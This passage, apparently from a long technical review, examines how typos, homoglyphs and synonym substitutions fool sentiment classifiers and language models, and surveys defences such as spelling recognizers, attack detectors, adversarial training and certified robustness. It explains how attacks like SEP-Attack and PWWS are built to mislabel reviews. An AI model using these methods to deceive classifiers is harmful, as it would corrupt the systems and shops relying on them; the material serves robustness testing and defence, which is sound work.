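The second and third versions are almost equally long, but only the third adds more criticism. One classifier would label all three, and the same attack would run on each, first with a limit of one, two or three changed words and then with a percentage limit. If length itself protects a review, the second version should be harder to flip than the first under the fixed limits. If repeated opinions protect it, only the third version should be harder to flip than the first.

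The classifier's training data should include reviews of all these lengths, with the same share of positive reviews at each. Otherwise the classifier may use length as a clue to the label. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) gives an example from news, where 72% of the real articles in the training data filled BERT's 512-token limit but only 45% of the fake ones did. When real articles were shortened for the test, BERT's accuracy on them fell to as low as 12%.

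A tester who compares separate groups of naturally short and long reviews would need about 400 correctly classified reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 20% and 12.7%. Testing three versions of each review would normally require fewer reviews, because differences in subject and style affect all three versions alike.

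## Large language models as review classifiers

Prompting a large language model removes the need to train a classifier on labelled reviews, because the model has already learned from a huge and varied body of text. Some of that text contains typos and slang, which may help the model read misspelled reviews. In published tests, models differ widely in how well they handle typos, but few of those tests used reviews.

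### From prompt to label

The user gives the model a review and an instruction that lists the allowed labels. The model then calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In classification, it normally outputs the most likely token, then repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Small changes to the prompt can affect the result. When Ouyang and colleagues added three labelled sample reviews to their ChatGPT prompt, accuracy fell slightly, mainly on positive reviews. Adding just one neutral or negative sample seemed to help.

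A large language model answers in ordinary text, so another program has to match its answer to a label. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) ignored capitals and punctuation but counted any answer that was not on the list of labels as wrong. One small reasoning model scored zero on one of the paper's tests because it reached its 20-token limit before giving an answer. A review classifier that answers "mixed" when the only labels are "positive" and "negative" would also be marked wrong, even if "mixed" is a fair description of the review.

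Some providers also supply the probabilities, which can serve as a confidence score. Suppose a model assigns the battery review a probability of 0.90 for "negative" and 0.06 for "positive", with the other 0.04 spread over all other answers. Dividing 0.90 by the two labels' total of 0.96 gives a confidence of about 0.94. The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so longer labels tend to get lower scores.

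### Reading a misspelled word

A language model learns to predict the next token. Text from the internet contains common misspellings such as "terible", and a model can better predict what follows a misspelling by treating it like the correct word. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why the models they tested were more robust to realistic typos than to crude ones.

Context can help with a rarer typo. In "Tegrible battery, died after two days", the second half makes praise unlikely and may be enough for the model to classify the review without the misspelled word. A correct label therefore doesn't prove that the model recovered "terrible". A review that consists only of "Tegrible battery" gives the model much less context.

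Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme case in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They gave models school maths problems in which every character was a separate token, so the models never received a whole word. The table shows the share of problems the models solved.

| Model | Normal tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 58.9% | 24.0% |
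| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 93.6% | 88.3% |

The larger models lost little performance, so they can evidently recognize words from their letters. Size helped much less in the tests by Altıntaş and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues. Those tests changed the characters themselves, whereas here every letter was still correct and in order.

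Misleading tokens did far more harm than splitting text into single characters. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every character in a set of problems, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still solved 43% of them, or 58% with step-by-step reasoning. When they inserted the letter "A" instead, the model solved 3%. The tokenizer often merged the "A" with neighboring letters, and the extra damage disappeared when the researchers forced the tokenizer to keep all characters separate.

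The models did not seem to remove the noise one character at a time. When Qwen3 rewrote a damaged problem, it produced "the" as a single token, not as three letters. Some of its attention also went mainly to the real characters. Zhuo and colleagues infer that the model recovers the words internally before it writes anything, although they call their evidence a first attempt.

Writing out a clean version of the text also helped. The same model's score rose from 43% to 79% when the prompt included one worked example of such a rewrite. A classifier that must answer in one word cannot do this and has to rely on whatever it recovers internally. However, a few typos damage a review much less than a foreign character after every letter does.

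### ChatGPT in January 2024

In January 2024, Ouyang and colleagues published the best-known test of a prompted model on perturbed product reviews. It is now dated, because it describes ChatGPT as it was then. They changed one word per text in Amazon reviews, which averaged 50 words, and in critics' sentences from SST, which averaged 19. The labels were positive, neutral and negative.

| Change | Accuracy, Amazon | Accuracy, SST | Reported success, Amazon | Reported success, SST |
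|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 80.7% | | |
| Homophone | 84.5% | 74.2% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Typo | 76.4% | 61.3% | 12.7% | 19.4% |
| Homoglyphs | 65.4% | 74.2% | 24.0% | 12.9% |
| Synonym | 57.8% | 38.7% | 36.4% | 52.0% |

Synonyms did the most harm on both datasets. Homoglyphs did more harm on the longer Amazon reviews than on the critics' sentences, while typos and synonyms did more harm on the critics' sentences.

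The rows are not a fair comparison of the types of change, because the researchers chose the words in different ways. For homoglyphs and homophones, they picked words with VADER, a program that scores sentiment using a dictionary, and for homoglyphs they replaced every letter of the chosen word. For synonyms, they used the PWWS attack by Ren and colleagues, which searches for the most damaging replacement. PWWS normally requires confidence scores, and the researchers do not explain where these came from when ChatGPT answered in one word.

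A neutral label also makes the answer easier to change. Replacing "fabric" with "cloth" in a critic's phrase "fabric of complex ideas" changed ChatGPT's answer from positive to neutral, a smaller error than labeling praise as negative. In another example, homoglyphs in the word "one" changed the label of "one long string of cliches" from neutral to negative, which many readers would consider the better label.

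The perturbation may not have caused all of the label changes. Ouyang and colleagues found that ChatGPT could give different responses to the same input on two devices at the same time. They did not report how often an unaltered review got a different label when submitted twice, so nobody can subtract those changes from the results.

ChatGPT's 89.4% accuracy on unaltered Amazon reviews is slightly lower than a program would have scored by always answering "positive", because most reviews in the sample were positive. Replacing one word per review with a synonym lowered accuracy by 32 points to 57.8%, far below that baseline. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system can be robust in real applications, with synonyms as a minor weakness, but a loss this large would probably matter to a shop using it.

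### How many sentences were in the test?

The paper gives a sample of 1,101 sentences for SST. Accuracy on that sample must be a multiple of 1/1,101, but three of the four different accuracies in the paper are not, while all four are multiples of 1/31.

| Texts | Reported accuracy | As a fraction of 31 | Nearest value with 1,101 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.8065 | 25/31 | 0.8065 |
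| Homoglyphs or homophones | 0.7419 | 23/31 | 0.7421 |
| Typos | 0.6129 | 19/31 | 0.6131 |
| Synonyms | 0.3871 | 12/31 | 0.3869 |

The differences are tiny, but rounding cannot explain them. A random four-digit number would match a multiple of 1/31 only about 0.3% of the time, so four matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The SST results therefore probably come from 31 sentences, or possibly a small multiple of 31, although the paper does not mention a smaller sample.

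The Amazon figures have a similar problem. The accuracy on unaltered reviews is possible with the stated sample of 983 (879/983 = 0.8942), but none of the four accuracies after a perturbation is. For typos, the paper gives 0.7636, while the nearest possible values are 0.7630 and 0.7640. This may be because the researchers left out reviews their program could not alter. In that case, the "before" and "after" figures describe different sets of reviews.

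The success rates also seem to use two denominators. On SST, typos reduced the number of correct labels from 25 to 19, and the reported success rate is 6/31 = 19.4%. Synonyms reduced it from 25 to 12, and the reported rate is 13/25 = 52.0%, which counts only sentences that ChatGPT had first labelled correctly. With 25 as the denominator, the rate for typos would be 24%. On Amazon reviews, the success rate for synonyms is also close to the relative drop in accuracy, while the other three rates are close to the absolute drop.

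If the sample was 31 sentences, each one counts for 3.2 percentage points. The homoglyph result on SST is then a net loss of two correct labels, which is too few to show that short texts resist homoglyphs better. The typo result is also weak evidence for Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that short reviews are easier to attack with typos, because the margin of error around 19.4% is about 14 points and the Amazon rate of 12.7% is well within it. Only the synonym result is large enough to be convincing evidence of a loss in accuracy, and the difference between the two datasets is uncertain even for synonyms.

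### Typos in newer models

More recent studies cover many more models but use other tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters in up to 12 languages. They added typos to 10%, 40% or 70% of the words, but none to the instructions.

Typos had the least effect on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the task closest to sentiment analysis. The Qwen models' accuracy hardly changed at a typo rate of 10%, and the OLMo models lost less than ten points even at 70%. On maths problems, the Qwen models' score fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest rate. Adding more solved examples to the prompt did not make the models more resistant. Additional training to follow instructions raised scores on clean text but sometimes increased the loss from typos.

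Ganesh and colleagues asked 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters to sort requests to a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm, into 60 categories. The requests averaged 6.8 words, about as short as the battery review. Typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 percentage points among the 28 models that classified more than 30% of the clean requests correctly.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from typos (points) | Accuracy with typos |
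|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% |

A model's accuracy on clean requests did not predict how much accuracy it lost to typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean requests but lost nine times as much accuracy as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for input with many typos, but subtracting the losses from the clean scores puts the two models only one point apart. With 500 requests and only one random set of typos, a one-point difference means little. Qwen2-7B-Instruct might be the better choice for a shop whose reviews are mostly clean.

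In the study, converting the requests to lower case also did not harm any of the 28 models. The requests in this dataset were already in lower case, so the result provides little evidence about reviews. A proper test would need reviews that contain capitals, such as "TERRIBLE".

These losses cannot be assumed to hold for sentiment analysis. With 60 categories, several of them close in meaning, a damaged word can easily lead the model to choose a neighbouring category. It is less likely to change the result when a review classifier has only two labels. A six-word request also often depends on one noun, while the six-word review "Terrible battery, died after two days" contains two signs that it is negative.

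### Synonyms prepared on other classifiers

Synonym substitution still works against some language models, even if the attacker never sees their confidence scores. *SEP-Attack* uses four older classifiers to prepare altered texts, then submits up to ten versions to the target model.

The attacker does not know which of the four classifiers most resembles the target, so the program tries several ways of weighting them. For each weighting, it replaces more words than its limit allows, then restores original words until the text is back within the limit. It prefers versions that still mislead the four classifiers after a further change of synonym, because a version that works only with one exact choice of words is less likely to fool a new model.

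The table shows results on Yelp reviews. The last column is A′ = A × (1 − S), calculated from the published figures.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.1% | 93.0% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.6% | 72.9% | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.2% | 65.0% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.0% | 64.4% | 34% |

The three language models mislabelled fewer of the attacked reviews than BERT did, but still about two thirds or more. BERT may have done worse partly because two of the four stand-ins, ALBERT and RoBERTa, are closely related to it. The two older attacks in the comparison also prepare their texts on stand-ins, but they succeeded against the language models only 9% to 22% of the time.

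The attack succeeds if any of its ten versions works, so a seller who can post only one should expect a lower success rate. If each version had an independent 10% chance of working, the attack would succeed 65% of the time.

The success rate counts changed labels, but some substitutions may also have changed the review's opinion, as other substitution attacks did in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The attack also had more words to choose from in Yelp reviews than it would in a short product review. On news articles, which are shorter, its success rate against the same three language models was 32% to 42%, although sorting news by topic is also a different task.

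*SEP-Attack* appeared in 2026, but the language models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. None of the studies described here tested a current frontier model on misspelled product reviews. Results from ChatGPT and small open models are not a substitute for such a test, because losses from typos differed by more than 20 points even between models of similar size.

A shop can run the test itself at little cost by submitting a few hundred of its own reviews, each twice unaltered and once with typos. Comparing the two unaltered runs shows how often the label changes by chance. If typos change none of 300 labels, the true rate of change is probably below 3/300, or 1%.

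### Typos and confidence thresholds

Many companies would accept only some labels automatically, such as those with confidence above a threshold, and have a person read the other reviews. This works only if the model's confidence is close to its accuracy. On the clean voice-assistant requests, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 34 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's by 7 points.

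Since early 2026, developers have released decision models for this kind of use. These models take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing an answer. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examined seven open models with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters. Typos in 20% of the longer content words lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points on tasks such as medical triage and sentence comparison. None of the typos were in words such as "not" and "never", which matter a great deal in reviews.

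The confidence score that these models return is not the probability of being right. In the software that Delaunay used, it is

c = (p − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K),

where p is the highest probability and K is the number of options. With two labels and p = 0.95, c is 0.90. With three labels and the same p, it is 0.925. A slightly older version of the software used a different formula, which would give 0.71 for the two-label case. A company with a threshold of 0.8 on this score would have rejected that prediction before the update and accepted it afterwards.

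A threshold also implies an accuracy target, for example that at least 95% of the accepted labels are correct. Suppose a classifier accepts 800 of 1,000 clean reviews and labels 772 of them correctly, or 96.5%. If typos make 16 of those labels wrong without pushing the confidence below the threshold, only 756 of the 800 are correct, or 94.5%, which is below the target. If the typos had lowered the confidence enough, a person would have checked those reviews and the target would have been met.

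*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with Jev, a commercial decision model of unpublished size, and the 322-million-parameter version of Laya, an open model. The task was again to classify voice-assistant requests, this time with five options each. Brom and Li repeatedly chose a threshold from random samples of clean requests, with a safety margin for sampling error, and checked whether 95% of the accepted answers to other requests were correct. The noisy requests had typos in 10% of the words, some swapped words, and no punctuation or accents.

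| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Promise broken, clean | Promise broken, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Laya, further trained, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Laya, further trained, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |

Jev lost only 1.3 points of accuracy in English, yet three quarters of its thresholds no longer met the promised accuracy. The method for choosing thresholds probably explains much of this. It picks the lowest threshold that meets the promised accuracy, so a model that is already right 96% or 97% of the time on clean text can accept almost everything. That leaves a margin of only one or two points, which ordinary typos use up. In Portuguese, Jev's clean accuracy was only 95.0%, so the thresholds had to be stricter, and more of them still met the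 promised accuracy.

Typos chosen to lower a model's confidence can change even very confident decisions. Brom and Li attacked the further-trained Laya on 200 Portuguese requests, adding one typo at a time and always picking the one that lowered its confidence most. One typo changed 27.5% of the decisions, two changed 59% and three changed 77.5%. Before the attack, the median probability Laya assigned to the decisions that later changed was 0.9999.

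That number is for the clean text, but a company sees only the confidence for the text it receives. When "open temperature" became "open temprature", Laya changed its classification from a weather request to a request to play music, and its confidence fell from 0.9993 to 0.33. A threshold of 0.9 would have caught this mistake, but not one in a Portuguese example, where the wrong answer had a confidence of 0.92. The broken promises in the table are therefore better evidence of the practical risk than the high confidence before the attack.

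A company that wants its threshold to hold for real reviews has to choose it on real reviews, with their typos left in. It also needs enough of them. Under the rule used by Brom and Li, even a sample without a single error supports a promise of accuracy α only if the number of accepted reviews, n, satisfies

α^(n + 1) ≤ 0.05.

This takes 58 accepted reviews for α = 0.95 and 298 for α = 0.99. Any mistakes in the sample raise these numbers.

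## Defences: correcting the text, training the model and proving limits

A company can correct a review before classifying it, or train the classifier to tolerate typos and word substitutions. Some methods also prove that no change within a stated limit can alter the label. Most of these defences slightly reduce accuracy on unaltered reviews, and none of them protects against every kind of change.

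### Correcting the spelling

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a small network in front of the classifier to guess the intended words. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the counts of the letters in between, so "battery" and "battrey" have the same representation. An LSTM then reads the sentence in both directions and uses the surrounding words to help predict each word. They trained the network to restore film reviews that a program had filled with random typos.

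This word recognizer knows the 10,000 most useful words from its training sentences and returns "unknown" for the rest. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling an unknown word:

- pass it to the classifier as typed
- replace it with "a", a neutral word that is about equally common in praise and criticism
- consult a second network, which they trained on IMDB reviews and which knows 78,000 words.

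The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) on critics' sentences from the two-label version of SST. The attacker tried every permitted edit on the recognizer and BERT together, so the figures reflect attempts to get around the defence.

| Defence | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recognizer, unknown words as typed | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
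| Recognizer, second network | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Using the neutral word lowered accuracy on clean sentences by two points and restored about two thirds of the accuracy lost to one edit. Changed meaning accounts for little of the remaining loss. Readers found the original sentiment in 48 of 50 successfully attacked sentences, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

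The attacker could edit only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and could not change very common words. The figures therefore don't cover homoglyphs, inserted spaces or a wrong first letter, which would probably be harder to handle for a network that relies on first and last letters.

### Few errors and few outputs

The recognizer that made the fewest mistakes was not the best defence. When every eligible word contained a typo, the version with the second network got 6.9% of words wrong and the version with the neutral word got 10.6% wrong, yet the neutral word protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a second quantity, sensitivity:

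sensitivity = average of (distinct inputs that reach the classifier ÷ perturbations tried).

Suppose an attacker can misspell "Terrible" in 100 ways and the recognizer restores 90 of them. If it turns the other ten into "a", the classifier receives two distinct inputs, and the sensitivity is 2%. If it passes those ten on as typed, the classifier receives eleven distinct inputs, and the sensitivity is 11%. The recognizer's error rate is 10% in both cases, but in the second the attacker has ten wrong inputs to choose from instead of one.

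When the text corrector was placed before BERT, the measured sensitivity was 30.3% if it left unknown words as typed, 14.7% if it passed them to a second network and 11.3% if it replaced them with a neutral word.

Sensitivity also explains why a character model is a weak defence against an attacker. Almost every misspelling of "beautiful" gives a word-vocabulary network the same "unknown" entry, but each one gives a character model a different input. One edit chosen by an attacker lowered the accuracy of a word-based LSTM from 79.2% to 58.6%, and that of a character-based one from 70.3% to 32.6%. Tao and colleagues found that reading characters helped CANINE with random noise, and Altıntaş and colleagues found that reading bytes helped with some kinds of typo, but neither group searched for the worst edit.

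### One code for many spellings

The defence in *Robust Encodings* (2020) limits the attacker's choices more strictly. A fixed function α turns the review x into a series of codes, and the classifier g receives only the codes:

f(x) = g(α(x)).

If "terrible", "terible" and "terrbile" share a code, swapping one for another cannot change the classifier's output. Any classifier can take the encoded text as input, and the same encoding can work for several tasks.

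A misspelled review then has only a few possible encodings, so a program can test them all. If typos could give each of the six words in the battery review one of two codes, the program would have 2⁶ = 64 versions to check. If the classifier labels all 64 correctly, no typos allowed by the rules can make it mislabel the review.

The drawback is that words with the same code become indistinguishable. "Bad" is one letter away from both "bag" and "sad", so an encoding that merged all such neighbours would lose a good deal of information. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) examined the same problem for synonyms. They linked every word to its near-synonyms, those words to theirs, and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

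### What correction damages and what it misses

Correction can harm text that was already correct. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, the recognizer replaced correctly spelled names with the neutral word, which lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%. In product reviews, the names at risk are those of brands and product models. Losing one may not affect the sentiment label, but a company that counts complaints by brand would miss the complaint.

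Mishandling slang is more likely to change the label, because slang often carries the opinion. If "meh" isn't in the recognizer's vocabulary, the review "Meh battery" becomes "a battery". Stretched words such as "soooo" can lose their emphasis or disappear. Training the recognizer on the shop's reviews and adding the shop's product names to the vocabulary should reduce these losses.

Correction also doesn't help against near-synonyms, as in "Dreadful battery, perished after two days". A recognizer that uses context may turn "dyed" back into "died", but a near-synonym already fits the context.

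Even with the best version of the recognizer, a single typo made BERT mislabel about 15 in every 100 sentences it would otherwise have got right. *FireBERT* (Mein, Hartman and Morris, 2020) is therefore too optimistic in calling misspelling attacks "easily thwarted with preprocessing".

### Detecting and repairing altered reviews

Another approach is to look for signs of an attack. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start from the idea that an altered text is less stable than a natural one. Their program ranks the words by gradient, masks the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far the vector of the whole text moves each time:

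s = 1 − cos(original vector, vector with the word masked).

On average, s was 0.014 for unaltered texts and 0.028 for attacked ones. A small network uses the pattern of these values to decide whether someone has altered the text. The table shows how often it was right (%) when the attacks targeted RoBERTa.

| Reviews | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 89.9 | 83.6 | 92.7 |
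| IMDB | 91.9 | 84.5 | 95.8 |

With DeBERTa, a related model, accuracy on IMDB reviews altered by BERT-Attack was only 75.5%.

These accuracies do not show the false-alarm rate separately, and that rate matters most to a shop because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of attacked reviews and 90% of unaltered ones, and 100 of 10,000 reviews are attacks. It catches 90 attacks but also flags 990 unaltered reviews, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

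The detector also has to learn from examples of attacks, and it can do much worse on a type it wasn't trained on. When trained on DeepWordBug's character edits, it had an F1 score of 0.943 on the same attack but 0.649 on BERT-Attack's word substitutions. It needs the classifier's gradients too, so a shop that uses another company's classifier would have to compute them on a stand-in model.

It is possible to repair a review without identifying which words are suspicious. El Lel and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks*, make nine copies of a review and replace about a third of the words in each, leaving out very common ones. The replacements are random words from the training reviews and need not be synonyms. The classifier labels all nine copies, and the average determines the final label. Many attacks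 stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the review close to the classifier's threshold, so random changes can restore the original label.

PWWS reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 93.5% to 4.4%, and voting restored it to 93%. Accuracy after repair averaged 83.7% across three attacks, three classifiers, and reviews from IMDB and Yelp. A second program that combined voting with two older methods reached 93.2%.

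About 82% of the texts the voting method flagged as attacks really were attacks. If the test set held equal numbers of attacked and unaltered reviews, the method wrongly flagged roughly 18% of the unaltered ones.

Random replacement suits long reviews better than short ones. In "Terrible battery", each copy has a one-in-three chance of losing the only word that expresses an opinion. The chance that at least five of the nine copies lose it is about 14%, and its replacement may express the opposite opinion. Voting can also fail badly on long reviews. One of the three defences in *FireBERT* replaces important words with near-synonyms and takes a vote over the predictions for the copies. It lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from about 90% to 52%.

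El Lel and colleagues also made their attacks on the undefended classifiers and repaired the altered text afterwards. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt. Testing on stored attacks can also make a defence look much more effective than it is. Mein and colleagues retrained BERT on the original IMDB data without any defence, then tested it on reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an earlier copy. The new copy's accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 0.2% for the earlier one, because the attack had fitted the earlier copy's quirks.

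### Training on altered reviews

Developers can add altered reviews to the training data in two ways. With random-noise augmentation, a program makes random typos or substitutions and keeps the original labels. With adversarial training, a program attacks the current classifier, adds the texts that fooled it to the training data, and repeats this as the classifier changes. Random-noise augmentation takes little computation, while adversarial training requires a search for texts that fool the classifier in every round.

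Neither helped much when Pruthi and colleagues attacked BERT with chosen character edits.

| Training of BERT | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Random typos added | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Successful attacks added | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |

The models learned their training examples well but could not handle typos in words they had not seen misspelled. A recognizer is trained on the correct spelling of every damaged word, but a sentiment classifier gets only one label for the whole sentence, which it can often predict correctly without using the damaged word.

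Training on random substitutions helped more on IMDB. When Jia and colleagues added four altered copies of each review to the training data, a convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%. Even with 64 copies, it stayed well below the network's accuracy on unaltered reviews. The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions, so the training data could cover only a tiny fraction.

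Adversarial training is also limited by the attack it uses. Jia and colleagues note that Ebrahimi and colleagues used a fast search during training, and that a search using more computation still fooled the resulting models. *FireBERT*'s version, which trains BERT on automatically chosen near-synonyms, reached 80% accuracy on stored TextFooler attacks in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. When TextFooler attacked the new model directly, accuracy was 32%, compared with 13% for ordinary BERT. The gap between 80% and 32% is wide, although Mein and colleagues warn that the two tests are not directly comparable.

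Training against one kind of edit may not help with another, because different edits give the classifier different input. Training BERT on "terible", which it splits into "te", "rib" and "le", may teach it that this sequence means "terrible", but teaches it nothing about "dreadful". In Pruthi and colleagues' tests, the effect differed even between types of typo. Training on random typos raised BERT's accuracy from 64.1% to 68.3% when letters were swapped, but lowered it from 46.2% to 43.6% when letters were inserted.

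The added texts must also have correct labels. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". Training on the changed text with its old label would teach the classifier a mistake.

### Guarantees for lists of synonyms

Certified robustness is a proof that no change to the text within a stated limit can alter the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and with such a proof. The true accuracy under the worst permitted changes is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any particular attack within the limit.

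Jia and colleagues give each word a list of up to eight permitted replacements and track the range of values the network could produce. A simple classifier might add up one number per word and label a review negative if the total is below zero.

| Part of the review | Permitted words | Values | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | terrible, awful, dreadful | −3.0, −2.6, −1.9 | −3.0 to −1.9 |
| died | died, perished | −1.5, −0.4 | −1.5 to −0.4 |
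| The other four words | no replacements | +0.5 in total | +0.5 |
| Total | 6 versions | | −4.0 to −1.8 |

The whole range is below zero, so all six versions are negative. One calculation has covered every combination.

In a real network, each word is a vector, and each number in that vector has its own range. The program carries these ranges through the layers. To find the highest possible output of a layer, it takes the top of the range where the weight is positive and the bottom where the weight is negative.

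The ranges can be wider than necessary. If two synonyms have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), both numbers range from 0 to 1, so the program must also allow for (1, 1), which is not the vector of any word. A layer that adds the two numbers gives exactly 1 for both synonyms, but the calculated range is 0 to 2. This extra width builds up from layer to layer.

Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, by minimising

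(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × highest loss within the ranges,

where κ sets the weight of the second term. The table shows results for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random synonyms added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Narrow ranges | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two columns, so it is known almost exactly for the last network. In exchange, clean accuracy dropped from 89% to 81%. Checking all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, whereas the genetic attack took over three hours.

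The proof covers only word substitutions on the lists, so it excludes typos, added words and synonyms that the lists omit. If a list wrongly includes "formidable" as a synonym for "terrible", the proof holds for a negative review of a "terrible battery" only if the classifier also labels "formidable battery" negative.

The method also works only for fairly shallow networks. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges grow exponentially with depth and are too wide to be useful for BERT. The paper's own method, CISS, reached a certified accuracy against word substitutions of 90.6% on Yelp and 76.5% on IMDB. SAFER, an earlier method in the same comparison, gained some robustness at the expense of clean accuracy, which fell from 96% to 82%.

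### Guarantees from deleting words

A guarantee that covers only word substitutions does not apply if an attacker adds even one word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets its limit by edit distance, the number of whole words an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. It uses a form of randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly damaged copies of a text and picks the most common label.

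CERT-ED makes thousands of copies of a review, deletes each word in each copy with probability p, and classifies what remains. An attacker who changes one word affects only the copies that keep that word, which is about one in ten when p = 0.9.

With two labels, let μ be a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the vote. The number of word edits that cannot change the result is then

r = log_p(1.5 − μ), rounded down.

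If p = 0.9 and μ = 0.75, log₀.₉(0.75) is 2.7, so the guarantee covers two edits. Because μ is estimated from a sample, each guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

Higher deletion rates give stronger guarantees but reduce accuracy. The table shows results for RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, which Huang and colleagues found to average 231 words.

| Words deleted | Clean accuracy | Median number of edits guaranteed |
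|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.5% | none |
| 50% | 94.3% | 0 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1 |
| 90% | 88.3% | 2 |
| 95% | 85.6% | 3 |
| 99% | 68.0% | 6 |

At 50%, even one edit would require μ to be exactly 1, which no sample can establish.

The defence also helps beyond the guaranteed limit. On a sample of IMDB reviews with 90% deletion, accuracy rose from 8% to 54% under the TextFooler attack and from 30% to 50% under DeepWordBug. Accuracy on the same reviews without an attack fell from 94.8% to 87.9%. Each full prediction and guarantee took 5,000 runs of the classifier, or about 3.3 seconds on a fast graphics processor.

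A film review that loses 90% of its words still has about 23 left, but a six-word review usually has one or none. The chance that all six words disappear is 0.9⁶ = 53%. The classifier gives every empty text the same label, so that label wins the vote for every six-word review, positive or negative.

A lower deletion rate does not rescue the battery review either. Suppose the classifier labels a copy negative if at least one complaint word survives, and positive otherwise. With k complaint words, the negative share of the vote is 1 − pᵏ. Putting this into the formula shows that a guarantee of one edit requires

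p − pᵏ ≥ 0.5.

The battery review has two complaint words, "Terrible" and "died", and p − p² is never more than 0.25, so no deletion rate is both high enough for one edit and low enough to keep the complaint. The condition can be met only with five or more complaint words, which few short reviews contain. If the classifier instead labels an uninformative copy "negative", the same problem affects short positive reviews.

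Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment can depend on a single adjective and that a few edits can change a text's meaning. Their guarantees also tend to cover more edits in longer texts. For news articles with 90% deletion, the published counts of covered texts imply a median guarantee of two edits in the shortest quarter (27 words on average) and four in the longest (51 words).

### Guarantees for single characters

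Abad Rocamora and colleagues, in their 2025 work on edit distance, avoid sampling by limiting how far one character edit can move the classifier's output. The margin is the score of the predicted label minus the score of the next best. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, called the Lipschitz constant, the number of edits that cannot change the label is at least

margin ÷ G, rounded down.

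When G = 1, a margin of 2.5 guarantees that two edits can't change the label, but a margin of 0.8 doesn't guarantee this for even one edit.

G is the product of the largest effects an edit can have at each layer of a convolutional network. At the first layer, the largest effect of an insertion or deletion is the length of the longest character vector, and the largest effect of a replacement is the largest distance between two character vectors. At the next layer, the changed character falls within several overlapping windows, so the layer's largest effect is the sum of the largest effects in each window. Training divides every layer's output by that layer's largest effect, which keeps G at or below 1.

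The table shows accuracy (%) for one version of the network. The attack is Charmer, which has an overlapping team of researchers.

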